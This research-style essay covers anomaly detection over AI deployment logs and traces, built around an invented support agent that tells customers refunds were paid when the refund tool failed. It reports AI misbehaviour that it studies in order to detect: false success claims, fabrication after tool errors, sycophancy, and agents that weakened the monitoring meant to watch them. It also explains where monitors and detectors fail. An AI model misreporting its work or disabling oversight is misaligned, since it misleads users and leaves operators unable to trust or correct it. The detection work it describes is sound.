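# Finding new kinds of AI failure by anomaly detection in deployment logs

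## Why some AI failures go unnoticed, and what anomaly detection could add

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that depart from a baseline, a description of what is usual. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) lists card fraud, network intrusion and industrial faults among its established uses. Operators of AI systems can also apply it to deployment logs, which record what people asked a system, what it did and how they reacted. The aim is to find failures that nobody has yet written a check for.

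Such failures exist because tests before release cover only what the testers thought of, and real use goes beyond that. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point to attacks, unplanned uses, and behaviour that emerges only in use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, similarly says that some failures in OpenAI's ChatGPT arise only once the model is exposed to the full range of what people do with it.

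### What the records contain

A deployment log holds a system's inputs and outputs, its tool calls, errors and timings, and users' reactions. A tool call is a request from a language model to other software, for instance to look up an order or pay out money. An agent is a system that uses such calls to work through a task in several steps. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, describe agent logs as semi-structured. The recording software fixes some fields in advance, such as the model's name and how one step relates to another, while the questions, retrieved documents and replies are mostly free text. A program can count error codes in a fixed field much more easily than misleading sentences in free text.

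A session is one conversation or one agent task, from the first request to the end, and is the usual unit for scoring. A trace is the ordered record of the steps in a session, and a span is the record of a single step. For example, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for such records, defines a span for a call to a generative model.

Whole sessions are worth keeping, not just replies, because some failures can't be recognized from a single reply. In one ChatGPT conversation that Sheahan reports, the assistant ended eight turns in a row by asking whether the user wanted the obvious next step. Asking once would have been polite, but the repetition annoyed the user, who told the assistant to stop. In another conversation, the user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and the assistant supplied one that deleted entire rows.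 The mistake was discovered only when the user ran the macro and reported that the data was gone. Without that message, the log would show a plausible answer to a plausible request.

The steps between request and answer matter too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that two runs can end in the same correct output even if the agent broke a rule or took a dangerous action in one of them. They write about benchmark tests, but their argument also applies to live use.

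A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, as opposed to a single bad output. Operators can repair the cause of a recurring failure, so *ProbeAgent* (2026), a framework for testing agents, groups failures by cause. A success rate does not show how a system fails. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) gives the example of a model that scores 75%, whose remaining runs could fail at random, in one systematic way, or catastrophically. Its analysis of 900 traces found recurring patterns, including agents that guessed the layout of a database instead of inspecting it and agents that replaced a missing item with a plausible substitute.

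A failure mode is novel if it fits no category in the operator's current list, so a failure that is novel to one company can already be on another's list.

### How operators learn of a failure

The most common safeguard is the monitor, a fixed check for a known failure mode. A monitor might count replies that contain a card number, or alert an engineer when a tool fails too often. It needs few resources to run on every session, and it will catch the same fault if it recurs. But each check has to be written from a description of the failure, so a monitor cannot identify a new failure mode, even if a side effect of one happens to trigger the check.

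*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 15 incidents in a personal assistant that Wu owns and operates, which has about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 further automated checks. Wu asked whether the checks in force at the time could have caught each incident. They could not have fully caught any of them, though they could have given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, the checks missed the problem because they had no category for it. The absence of full catches is partly due to selection, since Wu collected only incidents during which every automated indicator had stayed green for a while. The results also come from a single system whose operator did the classifying. The 12 cases without a category are more informative because they show why the incidents were missed, and that more diligence with the existing checks would not have helped.

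*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, and the tests it ran before release looked good. It began adding a sycophancy evaluation after withdrawing the update. OpenAI's checks were pre-release tests, not log monitors, but both can miss failures they weren't designed to measure. The example also shows that a failure can go unmeasured even when people in the company have a word for it.

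People report some of the failures that automated checks miss. Wu estimates that a human reader of the assistant's output noticed roughly 70% of the silent failures. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. The two shares are not comparable because Wu's collection leaves out failures that automated checks caught at once, but neither suggests that an operator could do without human reports.

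Some AI failures are reported outside the company concerned, including in incident databases. Editors of these databases select and describe reports of harms involving AI systems, and some also include near harms. The entries come from news coverage and public submissions, so failures that nobody noticed do not appear.

Human reports in general have this weakness, because they depend on someone noticing the failure. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the system's records contradict it. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that $686 has been refunded to their card, but the database contains no such refund. The customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive, and by then may blame the bank. Advani examined 1,730 failed runs in a benchmark of simulated customer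 service and found false success in 616 of them, or 36%. The share was 47% in retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Results from one benchmark don't establish that the chance to check caused this difference, but they are consistent with the idea that people report the failures they are able to see.

Users may also like what harms them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, and found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share fell well below average when a user's values or actions had actually been distorted, but stayed above average when a user had come to hold distorted beliefs. An operator who waits for complaints would therefore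 hear from users who regret what happened, but not from those who don't realize their beliefs are distorted.

Anomaly detection can find failures that nobody has described or complained about. A detector scores sessions, or groups of sessions, by how far they depart from a baseline. People or other programs then examine the highest-scoring ones. The operator gets a list of oddities, and somebody still has to work out which of them are failures.

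### Unusual, harmful and new

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation that is improbable under normal behaviour. If p(x) is the probability density of an observation x under normal behaviour, the anomalies are all observations with p(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold so low that normal behaviour seldom falls below it. Nobody knows p, so the operator has to estimate it from past sessions, which is difficult. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) describes a definition by Chandola and colleagues as the most common one. That definition presupposes a "well defined notion of normal behavior", which nobody has for everything that customers type into a chat window.

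The formula has no term for harm or for the operator's list of failure modes, so anomaly detection measures only whether something is unusual. Whether it is harmful and whether it is new are separate judgments. Events in real logs often have some of these three properties without the others.

Some rare sessions are harmless. If a customer asks a shop's assistant for its opening hours in rhyming Welsh verse and gets the right answer, almost any detector would rank the session near the top, and whoever reads it would waste two minutes. *Anomaly Detection using Principles of Human Perception* (2021) notes that many observations are rare, very different from the rest, and still of no interest. Some anomalies are even welcome. *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2020) includes both desired and undesired observations in the term.

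Harmful behaviour can also be common. Anthropic sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, reduced them to about 639,000 by filtering for unique users, and picked out those in which people sought personal guidance. It then used a classifier to detect sycophancy, such as praise out of proportion to the merit of an idea. The study, as quoted by Willison (2026), found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the guidance conversations, in 25% of those about relationships and in 38% of those about spirituality. Not all of these conversations will have done harm, and the figures depend on how sycophancy was defined for the classifier. But a fault shared by more than a third of the conversations on a subject is part of the baseline for that subject. A detector that looks for rare sessions will miss it, and may well flag the sessions in which the assistant disagreed with the user instead.

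New failures are hardest to detect when they look ordinary. Wu's assistant sends its owner regular digests of collected notes. One night a malformed character in a scraped text broke a request to a language model, and the server returned an error message. A logging mistake put that message where the next step expected content. The model at that step, which had been instructed to find themes across the notes, wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The owner received it as a routine digest, and no test failed. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a milder case. In a test, an agent did not check whether a flight booking had gone through, entered both flights in a real calendar as confirmed, and told the user that everything was complete. In both cases the final text looks like that of a successful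 run, so a detector that reads only final texts has little evidence of the failure.

The word "novelty" can mislead here. In statistics, a novelty is an observation from a new region of what counts as normal, which changes over time. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a new breed of cat. Questions about a product that went on sale yesterday are novelties of this kind, and nothing is wrong with them. A failure mode is novel only in the sense that the operator has no category for it, and it may have been in the log for a year.

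Anomaly detection is useful to the extent that harmful new failures leave an unusual trace, such as an odd order of steps, a burst of repeated questions, or a topic that grows after a software change. Some failures leave no such trace. When one does, the trace still has to stand out from the ordinary variety of use, and Ruff and colleagues warn that normal observations can differ from one another as much as they differ from anomalies.

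### A running example: refunds that never arrive

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A retailer's support agent handles 1,000,000 sessions a month. After a model update, in 50 sessions a month, the agent tells the customer that the retailer has paid a refund, although the refund tool returned an error. The retailer has no monitor for this failure.

The failure resembles the false successes that Advani found. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how often agents behave this way in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They made tools return unusable results and recorded what the model told the user. Under instructions like those of a deployed product, their main test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, never misled the user when the tool signalled an error. When the tool reported success but blacked out the requested value, 45.3% of the responses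 were dishonest because the model either asserted a value it did not have or gave a false reason for withholding it. An agent that announces a refund despite an explicit error is therefore doing something rare, which is consistent with a figure of 50 in a million. However, the experiment tested value lookups rather than payments, so it cannot supply a real rate for the shop.

Four measures describe how common such a failure is and how well a detector finds it:

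- Prevalence is the share of sessions in which the failure mode occurs, here 50 in 1,000,000, or 0.005%.
- Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are real failures.
- Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of sound sessions that the detector flags by mistake.

With 999,950 sessions a month free of this fault, even a very low false positive rate can bury the 50 that matter.

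The refund failure is harmful, and it is new to the retailer, but it is unusual only in some respects. The agent truthfully sends the same refund announcement to many other customers, and errors from the refund tool are presumably ordinary too. It is rare, however, for an error to be followed one step later by a message that the money has been sent, and this combination first appears after the update. A detector can pick it up only if the log contains the tool's response and links it to the message that followed.

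## Deciding what to record and how to represent it

An operator has to decide what to log before knowing which failures to expect. Wang and colleagues, who survey 90 studies of agent logs published between 2024 and August 2026, point out that later processing can't faithfully recover evidence that the recording software left out. They add that a larger log isn't necessarily more useful, because the evidence required depends on the question. Someone looking for unknown failures doesn't have the question yet, which is a reason to record broadly, as far as cost and privacy allow.

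### Where to record, and what

The survey distinguishes three places to record: the whole run, each call to a model or tool, and the messages between agents or other components. It also lists five kinds of information to record, from context to permissions. For each of these eight items, the table gives a hypothetical failure at the shop that would be invisible without that record.

| Record | Failure that is invisible without it |
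|---|---|
| The whole run, with its steps linked | The agent refunds the same order twice. Each payment looks correct on its own. |
| Each call to a model or tool | The agent claims to have checked the stock but never called the stock tool. |
| Messages between agents | One agent passes a customer's full payment details to another that needs only the order number. |
| Context, such as which agent acted and what it held in memory | The agent still holds the previous customer's order number and answers about the wrong parcel. |
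| Inputs and results | The agent announces a refund although the tool returned an error. |
| Timings, token counts and costs | After an update, the answers are still right but take four times as long. |
| Reasoning that the model exposes | The agent promises a delivery date that its own reasoning describes as a guess. |
| Permissions | The agent pays out 400 euros when its limit is 50, and the payment goes through. |

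According to Wang and colleagues, existing logging methods cover single calls, inputs and results well. They record messages between agents less consistently, and fewer of them record reasoning or permissions. AgentLeak, one of the studies in the survey, compared the final outputs of multi-agent systems with their internal messages and showed that the messages can leak private data even when the final output contains none. An operator who logs only the final output would miss such a leak.

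The case for recording whole runs gets stronger as runs get longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI's response included monitoring whole runs.

Chain of thought is the text that some models write before they answer. Reviewers can use it to tell an error from a deception. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) defines "fabricated facts" as information that a model presents as true although its chain of thought indicates otherwise. Without the chain of thought, the same reply looks like an honest mistake. But companies that rent a model from a developer often can't obtain its raw reasoning. Some software reconstructs the reasoning from inputs and outputs, but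 Wang and colleagues note that the result is an inference, since the agent never produced that text.

The survey's list has no separate entry for users' reactions. It should have one, because the method Sheahan describes for finding unknown failures starts from how users respond.

### Built in, or intercepted at the boundary

Recording software can be built into the program that runs the agent, for instance as a wrapper around each tool, or it can sit outside and intercept traffic at a boundary, such as the gateway through which requests reach the tools. Most methods in the survey are built in, which gives them the best view of prompts, reasoning and replies, but they capture only actions that pass through instrumented code. If an agent runs a script that deletes files, and nobody has wrapped the commands inside the script, the log records that the script ran but contains nothing about the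 files.

*TraceAegis* (2025), which detects abnormal agent behavior, uses the outside view. It relies on each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, all of which a gateway can collect without access to the agent's internal state. It leaves out prompts and reasoning because they are often confidential. At the shop, the refund tool's error would appear only in the gateway log and the message to the customer only in the chat transcript, so the retailer needs both records and a shared session number to connect them. Wang and colleagues found only a few methods that combine the inside and outside views.

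The outside view also helps when the agent can interfere with the record. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them, so operators should keep their records outside the agent's reach. Records also go missing by accident, and a session that has lost its tool record can look like one in which the agent called no tool. Numbering the steps consecutively makes the gap visible.

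Default settings also affect what a team records. OpenTelemetry marks the number of output tokens (the word fragments a model generates) as "Recommended", but marks input and output messages as "Opt-In". A team that records only the recommended fields would have the length of the agent's reply about the refund but not its text.

### Four ways to represent a session

Detectors compare sessions with one another, so each session needs a representation that lets a program measure similarity. Every representation discards some information. Three sessions at the shop illustrate what each representation loses. In all three, a customer asks for a 40-euro refund for a cracked kettle, and the agent looks up the order, calls the refund tool and replies.

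- In the false refund, the tool returns an error and the agent announces that the money is on its way.
- In the paid refund, the tool succeeds and the agent sends the same announcement.
- In the honest error, the tool returns an error and the agent apologizes that it could not pay.

The false refund has the same message as the paid refund and the same tool result as the honest error. A representation that keeps only the message or only the tool result will make the false refund identical to one of these two sound sessions.

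| Representation | False refund | Paid refund | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and timings | 2 tool calls, 1 error, 6 seconds | 2 tool calls, 0 errors, 6 seconds | 2 tool calls, 1 error, 6 seconds |
| Sequence of actions | look up, refund (error), reply | look up, refund (success), reply | look up, refund (error), reply |
| Embedding of the final message | close to other refund announcements | close to other refund announcements | close to other apologies |
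| Structured description | tool result: error; customer told: refund paid | tool result: success; customer told: refund paid | tool result: error; customer told: refund not paid |

**Counts and timings** turn a session into a short row of numbers. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) extracts 16 features from each trace, including token counts, delays, the path through agents and tools, prompt lengths and the model version. These numbers take little computation and storage, and they reveal much less about customers than transcripts do, but they lose the meaning of the text. The 16 features also come mainly from the records of model calls, because agent and tool records add little to the attributes the study measures. That choice would work badly for the refund failure, since half of the evidence is in the tool's record.

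**Sequences of actions** keep the order of events. They can reveal an agent that pays before looking up the order, or one that calls the same tool twelve times. They omit what happens inside each step, so a detector given only the label "reply" can't distinguish an apology from a false promise. The retailer could use finer labels, such as "reply that announces a payment", but a person or a program would then have to read the text to assign them.

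**Embeddings** keep the subject and tone of a text but blur its details. If the retailer embeds only the final message, the false refund announcement will look much like thousands of true ones. If it embeds the whole session, the error is included, but a line or two among several hundred words may barely change the result. Embeddings are also poor at representing what did not happen. *Insights Generator* (2026) uses language models to explore large sets of traces, and its instructions to the exploring model state that a search cannot match absence directly. The model must instead imagine the text an agent would have produced if it had performed the expected step, search for that text, and then compare groups of sessions.

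One way to avoid the blurring is to measure how two texts relate instead of embedding each by itself. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) adds nine measures of content to the record of each step, including how much a tool's result differs from the query that produced it. It represents the texts by their three-character fragments, without calling any model, and the full record takes a median of 0.67 milliseconds per step. The retailer would want a similar comparison between the tool's result and the message that follows. Character fragments capture spelling better than meaning, though, so this method might not separate "refund declined" from "refund issued".

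**Structured descriptions** are short forms that a language model fills in after reading the session. They are the only representation in the table that distinguishes the false refund from both sound sessions, because the model was given the tool's result and the form has a field for it. Given only the conversation, the model would probably write that the agent had refunded a satisfied customer. If the retailer then deleted the transcript, only this false claim would remain.

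When the aim is to find new kinds of failure, it is hard to choose which fields to record, because a field can presuppose a particular failure. For example, a retailer's agent might tell a customer that a refund was paid when the refund tool had returned an error. A field that records whether the agent's message contradicts the tool's result would expose this failure at once, but the retailer would add it only after thinking of such failures, and would then be writing a monitor for a known problem. More general fields that record what the tools returned and what the agent told the customer do not presuppose the failure. A detector can then flag the combination of "error" and "refund paid" because it is rare.

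Descriptions by language models are also unstable. Wang and colleagues observe that the same trace can yield different segments, labels or reconstructed reasoning, depending on how the analysis is set up. They recommend marking which parts of a description come straight from the record and which the model inferred, and keeping a link to the source. FOAP, a system in the survey that uses a language model to standardize events, also keeps the raw events, so an operator can correct a bad description or rewrite all descriptions with a new form.

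### Keeping the tool's result and the message together

All four representations depend on how the operator divides the session. *TrajAD* (2026), a framework for checking agents' runs, treats a thought, an action and the observation that follows as one unit. This puts the refund error at the end of one unit and the message to the customer in the next. A detector that scored each unit separately would rate both as ordinary.

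The record of a model call divides the session differently. In OpenTelemetry's standard, the input messages contain the chat history the model received. The standard's example of these messages includes a tool's response. So if the retailer switches on both opt-in fields, the record of the last model call holds the error in its input and the false announcement in its output. A detector could work on that record alone, as long as the representation keeps the input and output separate.

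This works only if the tool reports its own failure. If the payment service returns "success" and then loses the payment, the log will match what the agent said, and only the retailer's accounts will contradict it. Recording an order or payment number lets the retailer check the log against its accounts later.

### Sessions that never reach the detector

Operators rarely keep everything. Suppose 50 of the retailer's million monthly sessions contain a false refund, and the retailer stores a random 1% of all sessions. The sample will contain 0.5 false refunds on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The chance that it contains at least two, the fewest that could suggest a pattern, is about 9%.

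Williams and colleagues calculated in advance how rare a new type of failure could be before their sample was too small to find it. They assumed that their audit would find any type with at least ten examples in the sample, and they wanted at most a 0.5% chance that a given type would fall short of ten by chance. With about 700,000 conversations, the rarest type that meets this standard occurs in roughly 0.003% of them, which gives an expected 20 examples. By the same rule, the retailer would need about 400,000 sessions to be confident of at least ten false refunds. The assumption about the audit is generous, so the true requirement may be higher.

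Uneven sampling can reduce this drawback. The retailer could keep every session in which a tool returned an error and a random share of the rest. This would preserve all 50 false refunds, but the retailer would have to weight the two groups when estimating how common a failure is. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar correction for future studies of rare failures. The random share is still needed because some failures occur without a tool error.

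Evidence is also lost when logs are deleted. If logs are kept for only 30 days, the record of a session is already gone when a customer notices on a card statement six weeks later that the money never came. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that effective detection requires storing data long enough to correlate it across time and accounts. With its model Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and replies for at least 30 days. It did not offer the model under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider stores neither.

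Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company changed course less than three months after the launch. The headline somewhat overstates the change, because the standard policy still applies by default. But Anthropic plans to let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure that they control. In the meantime, it offers eligible customers zero retention for internal applications. CX Today also reports that OpenAI has announced a safety monitoring system that does not retain customers' prompts and outputs.

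These policies mainly concern misuse, but they also affect the search for new failures. If a check reads a session once and the text is then discarded, the operator learns only what the check was designed to look for. Someone who discovers a new failure in March cannot search February's sessions to see when it began. Operators can reduce this loss by keeping counts and error codes longer than text, or by storing descriptions without personal details, as Anthropic's analysis tool Clio does. A customer can also run the detector on its own systems and share only the findings.

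Consent and technical limits leave gaps even in very large collections. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, through which other companies' software calls the models. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software could not yet process. They say their estimates best represent the remaining traffic, and the same limit applies to their finding that GPT-5.4 showed no new type of misbehaviour.

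The excluded traffic probably differs from the rest in ways that matter. A model that misreads clauses in long contracts would do so mostly in conversations with attached files. If the retailer had built its support agent on an OpenAI model, the agent's sessions would arrive through the API, and all 50 false refunds would fall outside the 1.3 million conversations. A separate experiment in the same study used about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI's own employees, which covers some agentic work but not how outside customers use the product.

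## Scoring single sessions for how unusual they are

Once all sessions are represented the same way, the operator fits a detector to a baseline, such as sessions from a past month or sessions that went well. Detectors differ in what counts as a bad fit to that baseline, and this determines which failures they miss.

Most studies grade such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen session with a failure scores higher than a randomly chosen session without one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Because AUROC does not account for how rare failures are, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can still produce a review queue of almost entirely false alarms when failures are rare.

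### Distance from ordinary sessions

The simplest score is the distance from a session x to its k-th nearest neighbour in the baseline:

s(x) = d(x, xₖ)

Nearest-neighbour scoring assumes that ordinary sessions have close neighbours and failures do not. But a harmless oddity, such as a request in Welsh verse, also has no close neighbours, so it scores high. Repeated failures can score low because they are close neighbours of one another. If the retailer's baseline month contains 50 false refunds that look alike, each has 49 near-copies and gets a low score for any k up to 49. Using a baseline from before the update avoids this second problem.

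Some kinds of session also vary more than others. Questions about opening hours are nearly identical, while complaints differ widely, so scoring by distance alone would flag many complaint sessions in which nothing went wrong. The local outlier factor corrects for this by dividing the average density around a session's neighbours by the density around the session. A value near 1 means the session is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a value well above 1 means it is more isolated.

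Mahalanobis distance replaces the individual baseline sessions with a summary: the mean μ of the measures and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each measure varies and how the measures vary together. The squared distance is:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose the retailer looks at returns of several items and counts two things in each session: successful refund calls and refund confirmations sent to the customer. It standardises both counts, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two normally rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. For two standardised measures a and b, the formula becomes:

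D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

A session at (−1.5, 1.5) has few successful calls and many confirmations. Neither value alone is unusual, since about 13% of values in a bell-shaped distribution lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. But the squared distance is (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45. A session at (1.5, 1.5), with many of both, gets only 2.4. If the retailer ignored the correlation, both sessions would get 4.5.

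Mahalanobis distance assumes that ordinary sessions form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If refunds and stock questions form two separate clouds, the mean can fall in the empty space between them, and a strange session there would get a low score. The method also needs plenty of data to estimate the correlation between every pair of measures. There are 120 pairs for sixteen measures and more than eight million for an embedding of 4,096 numbers.

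### Isolation by random cuts

The isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, does not measure distance at all. A program draws a random sample of sessions, picks one measure at random and cuts the sample in two at a random value of that measure. It repeats this on each part until every session is alone or the tree reaches a set depth, and then grows many more such trees. A session in an empty region is usually alone after a few cuts, while a session in a crowd needs many. The score is:

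s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

Here E[h(x)] is the mean path length of session x, the average number of cuts on the way to it, and c(n) is the average path length for a sample of n sessions, about 10.24 when n is 256. With samples of that size, a session with a mean path length of 5 scores 2^(−5/10.24), or about 0.71, while a session with an average path length scores 0.5.

The method assumes that anomalies are few and that a few cuts can separate them. Because each cut uses only one measure, the method is poor at detecting unusual combinations of ordinary values. In the refund example, it would have to cut both counts at suitable values. If the retailer records 16 measures, only one cut in eight uses either count, and the other measures add mostly noise.

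### Errors of reconstruction and prediction

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to restore it. The score is the reconstruction error between the input x and the restored copy x̂:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

The operator trains the network on ordinary sessions, assuming it will reconstruct only what was common among them. But a network with too much capacity can also reconstruct failures, and one with too little can poorly reconstruct long sessions that contain no failures.

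*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes an autoencoder for agents' plans that shows the second problem. It compresses each plan into 128 numbers, regardless of length. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.96 for plans of two to five steps but 0.87 for those of eleven or more. When trained only to reconstruct plans, the network reached an F1 of 0.75 on validation data. Adding a second training goal, which brings the representation of a plan close to that of its task, raised this to 0.92.

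Advani first tried averaging the embeddings of all steps in a session and running standard detectors on the result. The best detector reached an F1 of 0.69, and the isolation forest only 0.53, because averaging dilutes a single odd step among many ordinary ones. Scoring each step and keeping the highest score avoids this, but long sessions are then more likely to score high by chance.

Another family of detectors predicts what comes next. If a session consists of events e₁, e₂ and so on, the surprise of an event, given the m events before it, is:

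s(eₜ) = −log p(eₜ | eₜ₋ₘ, …, eₜ₋₁)

The approach became prominent with DeepLog (2017), which detects anomalies in the logs of conventional software. A program first removes the variable parts of each message, such as numbers and addresses, to leave a template. A neural network then estimates how likely each template is to come next. DeepLog uses the template's rank rather than its surprise, and counts an event as normal if its template is among the K most probable (*LogGPT*, 2023). *ClusterLog* (2023) has the network read the ten previous events and sets K to nine.

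If the retailer's agent had only a dozen kinds of event, that setting would be useless because nearly anything would pass. The retailer would also need more specific labels for replies, or a false refund would still look like an honest error.

Detectors that check only the order of events also miss runs that follow the normal flow but contain unusual values, such as a refund of 4,000 euros for a 40-euro kettle. *MoniLog* (2023) calls these quantitative anomalies. DeepLog has a second network to detect them, which uses the variable values and the time since the previous event, according to *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023).

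Modeling the order of events may not require a neural network. In *Pinpointing Anomaly Events in Logs from Stability Testing*, Mäntylä and Varela (2022) compared a neural network with an N-gram model, which predicts the next event from counts of short sequences. On logs from a distributed file system, the N-gram model predicted 90.4% of events correctly and the neural network 90.0%. A retailer could reasonably start with an N-gram model.

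Some failures develop gradually, with no single step surprising enough to raise an alarm. For these, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* predicts the measurements of each next step and accumulates the surprise:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is the standardised surprise at step t, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum falls back towards zero while surprises stay below κ and grows when they persist above it. Because the sum takes time to grow, this method helps less with failures that start near the end of a session, such as a false refund announced in the last message. Across 1,002 runs with planted failures, it detected 40 percentage points more failures than a Mahalanobis score when at least nine steps followed the start of the failure, but only 9 points more when three or fewer did.

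A reviewer can't tell where to look from a high score for a whole session. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains a model only on successful runs, then uses it to mark the steps where a failed run departs from the usual course of successful ones. This method located errors better than prompting a language model to find them, and ran 200 to 5,000 times faster.

### Three studies of agent traces

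Results on agents' traces look strong, but their value as evidence about new failures depends on where the anomalies came from and what the developers knew about them.

| Study | Source of the anomalies | Use of failure labels | Failure type held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, November 2025 | They arose in test runs with varied prompts and models. A script labelled wrong paths, cycles and errors. | Some methods trained on labels. Others trained only on normal traces, with settings tuned on labelled data. | None |
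| Advani, January 2026 | GPT-5 inserted one to three bad steps into sound plans. | None in training. The threshold was chosen on labelled anomalies of the same synthetic kind. | None, but two outside collections of failures served as further tests |
| *TrajAD*, February 2026 | A program altered one step of a successful run, and a language model wrote the rest. | Training used labels for all three failure types. | None, but one experiment held out a subject area |

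The study of silent failures used traces from two assistants, one for stock-market questions and one for research and writing. The best detector trained without failure labels was support vector data description (SVDD), which draws a tight boundary around the normal traces. It classified 96.5% of the stock-market traces and 89.6% of the research traces correctly, compared with 98.0% and 94.8% for the best method trained on labels.

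But the test was easier than real use. About 62% of the stock-market traces were anomalous, so a program that called every trace anomalous would have been right 62% of the time. The labelling rule also overlapped with the measurements. Any trace in which an agent or tool ran more than once counted as a cycle, and the numbers of tools and steps were among the most influential features. The detectors could therefore succeed, to a large extent, by recovering the rule that produced the labels. SVDD missed 16 of the 438 anomalies in the stock-market test, including all 13 that the best supervised method missed. Some of the missed anomalies took a short wrong path without a cycle or an error, and their measurements looked normal.

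The published figures imply that SVDD wrongly flagged about 9 of some 270 normal stock-market traces, or 3.3%. At the same rate, the retailer would get about 33,000 false alarms a month while looking for 50 false refunds.

Trajectory Guard reached an F1 of 0.92 on anomalies generated by GPT-5. In one of them, a plan for changing a customer's phone contract contains the extra step "Search for new applications to download". Real mistakes may be less conspicuous than planted steps like this. Failures from outside collections are a better test because GPT-5 did not write them. The detector flagged 86% of 3,802 failures from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 from multi-agent systems.

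But neither collection included runs without failures, so these figures have no matching false positive rate. A detector that flagged every run would have scored 100%. The runs also came from different systems than the training data, so the detector may have reacted partly to an unfamiliar format.

TrajAD is closer to a monitor than to a detector, because its developers trained it on the three types of failure it had to find: failed tasks, wasted steps and carrying on when the agent should have stopped. Its training and test data contained 63,484 runs, half of them normal. In one experiment, the developers left embodied AI, in which agents act in a physical or simulated environment, out of the training data and then tested the model on those runs. Its F1, averaged over the normal and anomalous classes, was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% it reached when the training data included embodied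 runs. This is good evidence that the model can recognize familiar types of failure in an unfamiliar setting, but the experiment did not test whether it can recognize unfamiliar types.

### Do the scores carry over to new failures?

A detector trained only on sessions without failures may still miss some kinds of failure, because its developers often choose the measurements and thresholds with known failures in mind. None of the three studies tested this directly by keeping one type of failure out of the detector's development, including the tuning, and then checking whether the detector found it.

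*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* offers a partial test, using monitors trained only on healthy runs. The study first tested them on planted failures, such as endless loops and chains of tool errors. The main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of the loops, depending on the system. On natural failures, AUROC fell to between 0.31 and 0.42, meaning that the failures tended to score lower than the healthy runs. The monitors caught one of three fabrications and, even with a baseline matched for the randomness of the model's output, raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. These numbers come from a single-author preprint with very few natural failures, so they can't establish a general rate, but they do show that success with planted failures doesn't always carry over to natural ones.

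The same study tested its monitor on two benchmarks built by others. On one, the AUROC was 0.745, so the monitor usually ranked failures as more unusual than sound runs. But the threshold did not transfer to the new systems: set to flag 5% of sound runs, it caught only 4.8% of failures. On the other benchmark, the monitor caught 51% of cases in which an agent used excessive privileges, but only 4% of cases in which it gave inaccurate information, the category that would include the retailer's false refund.

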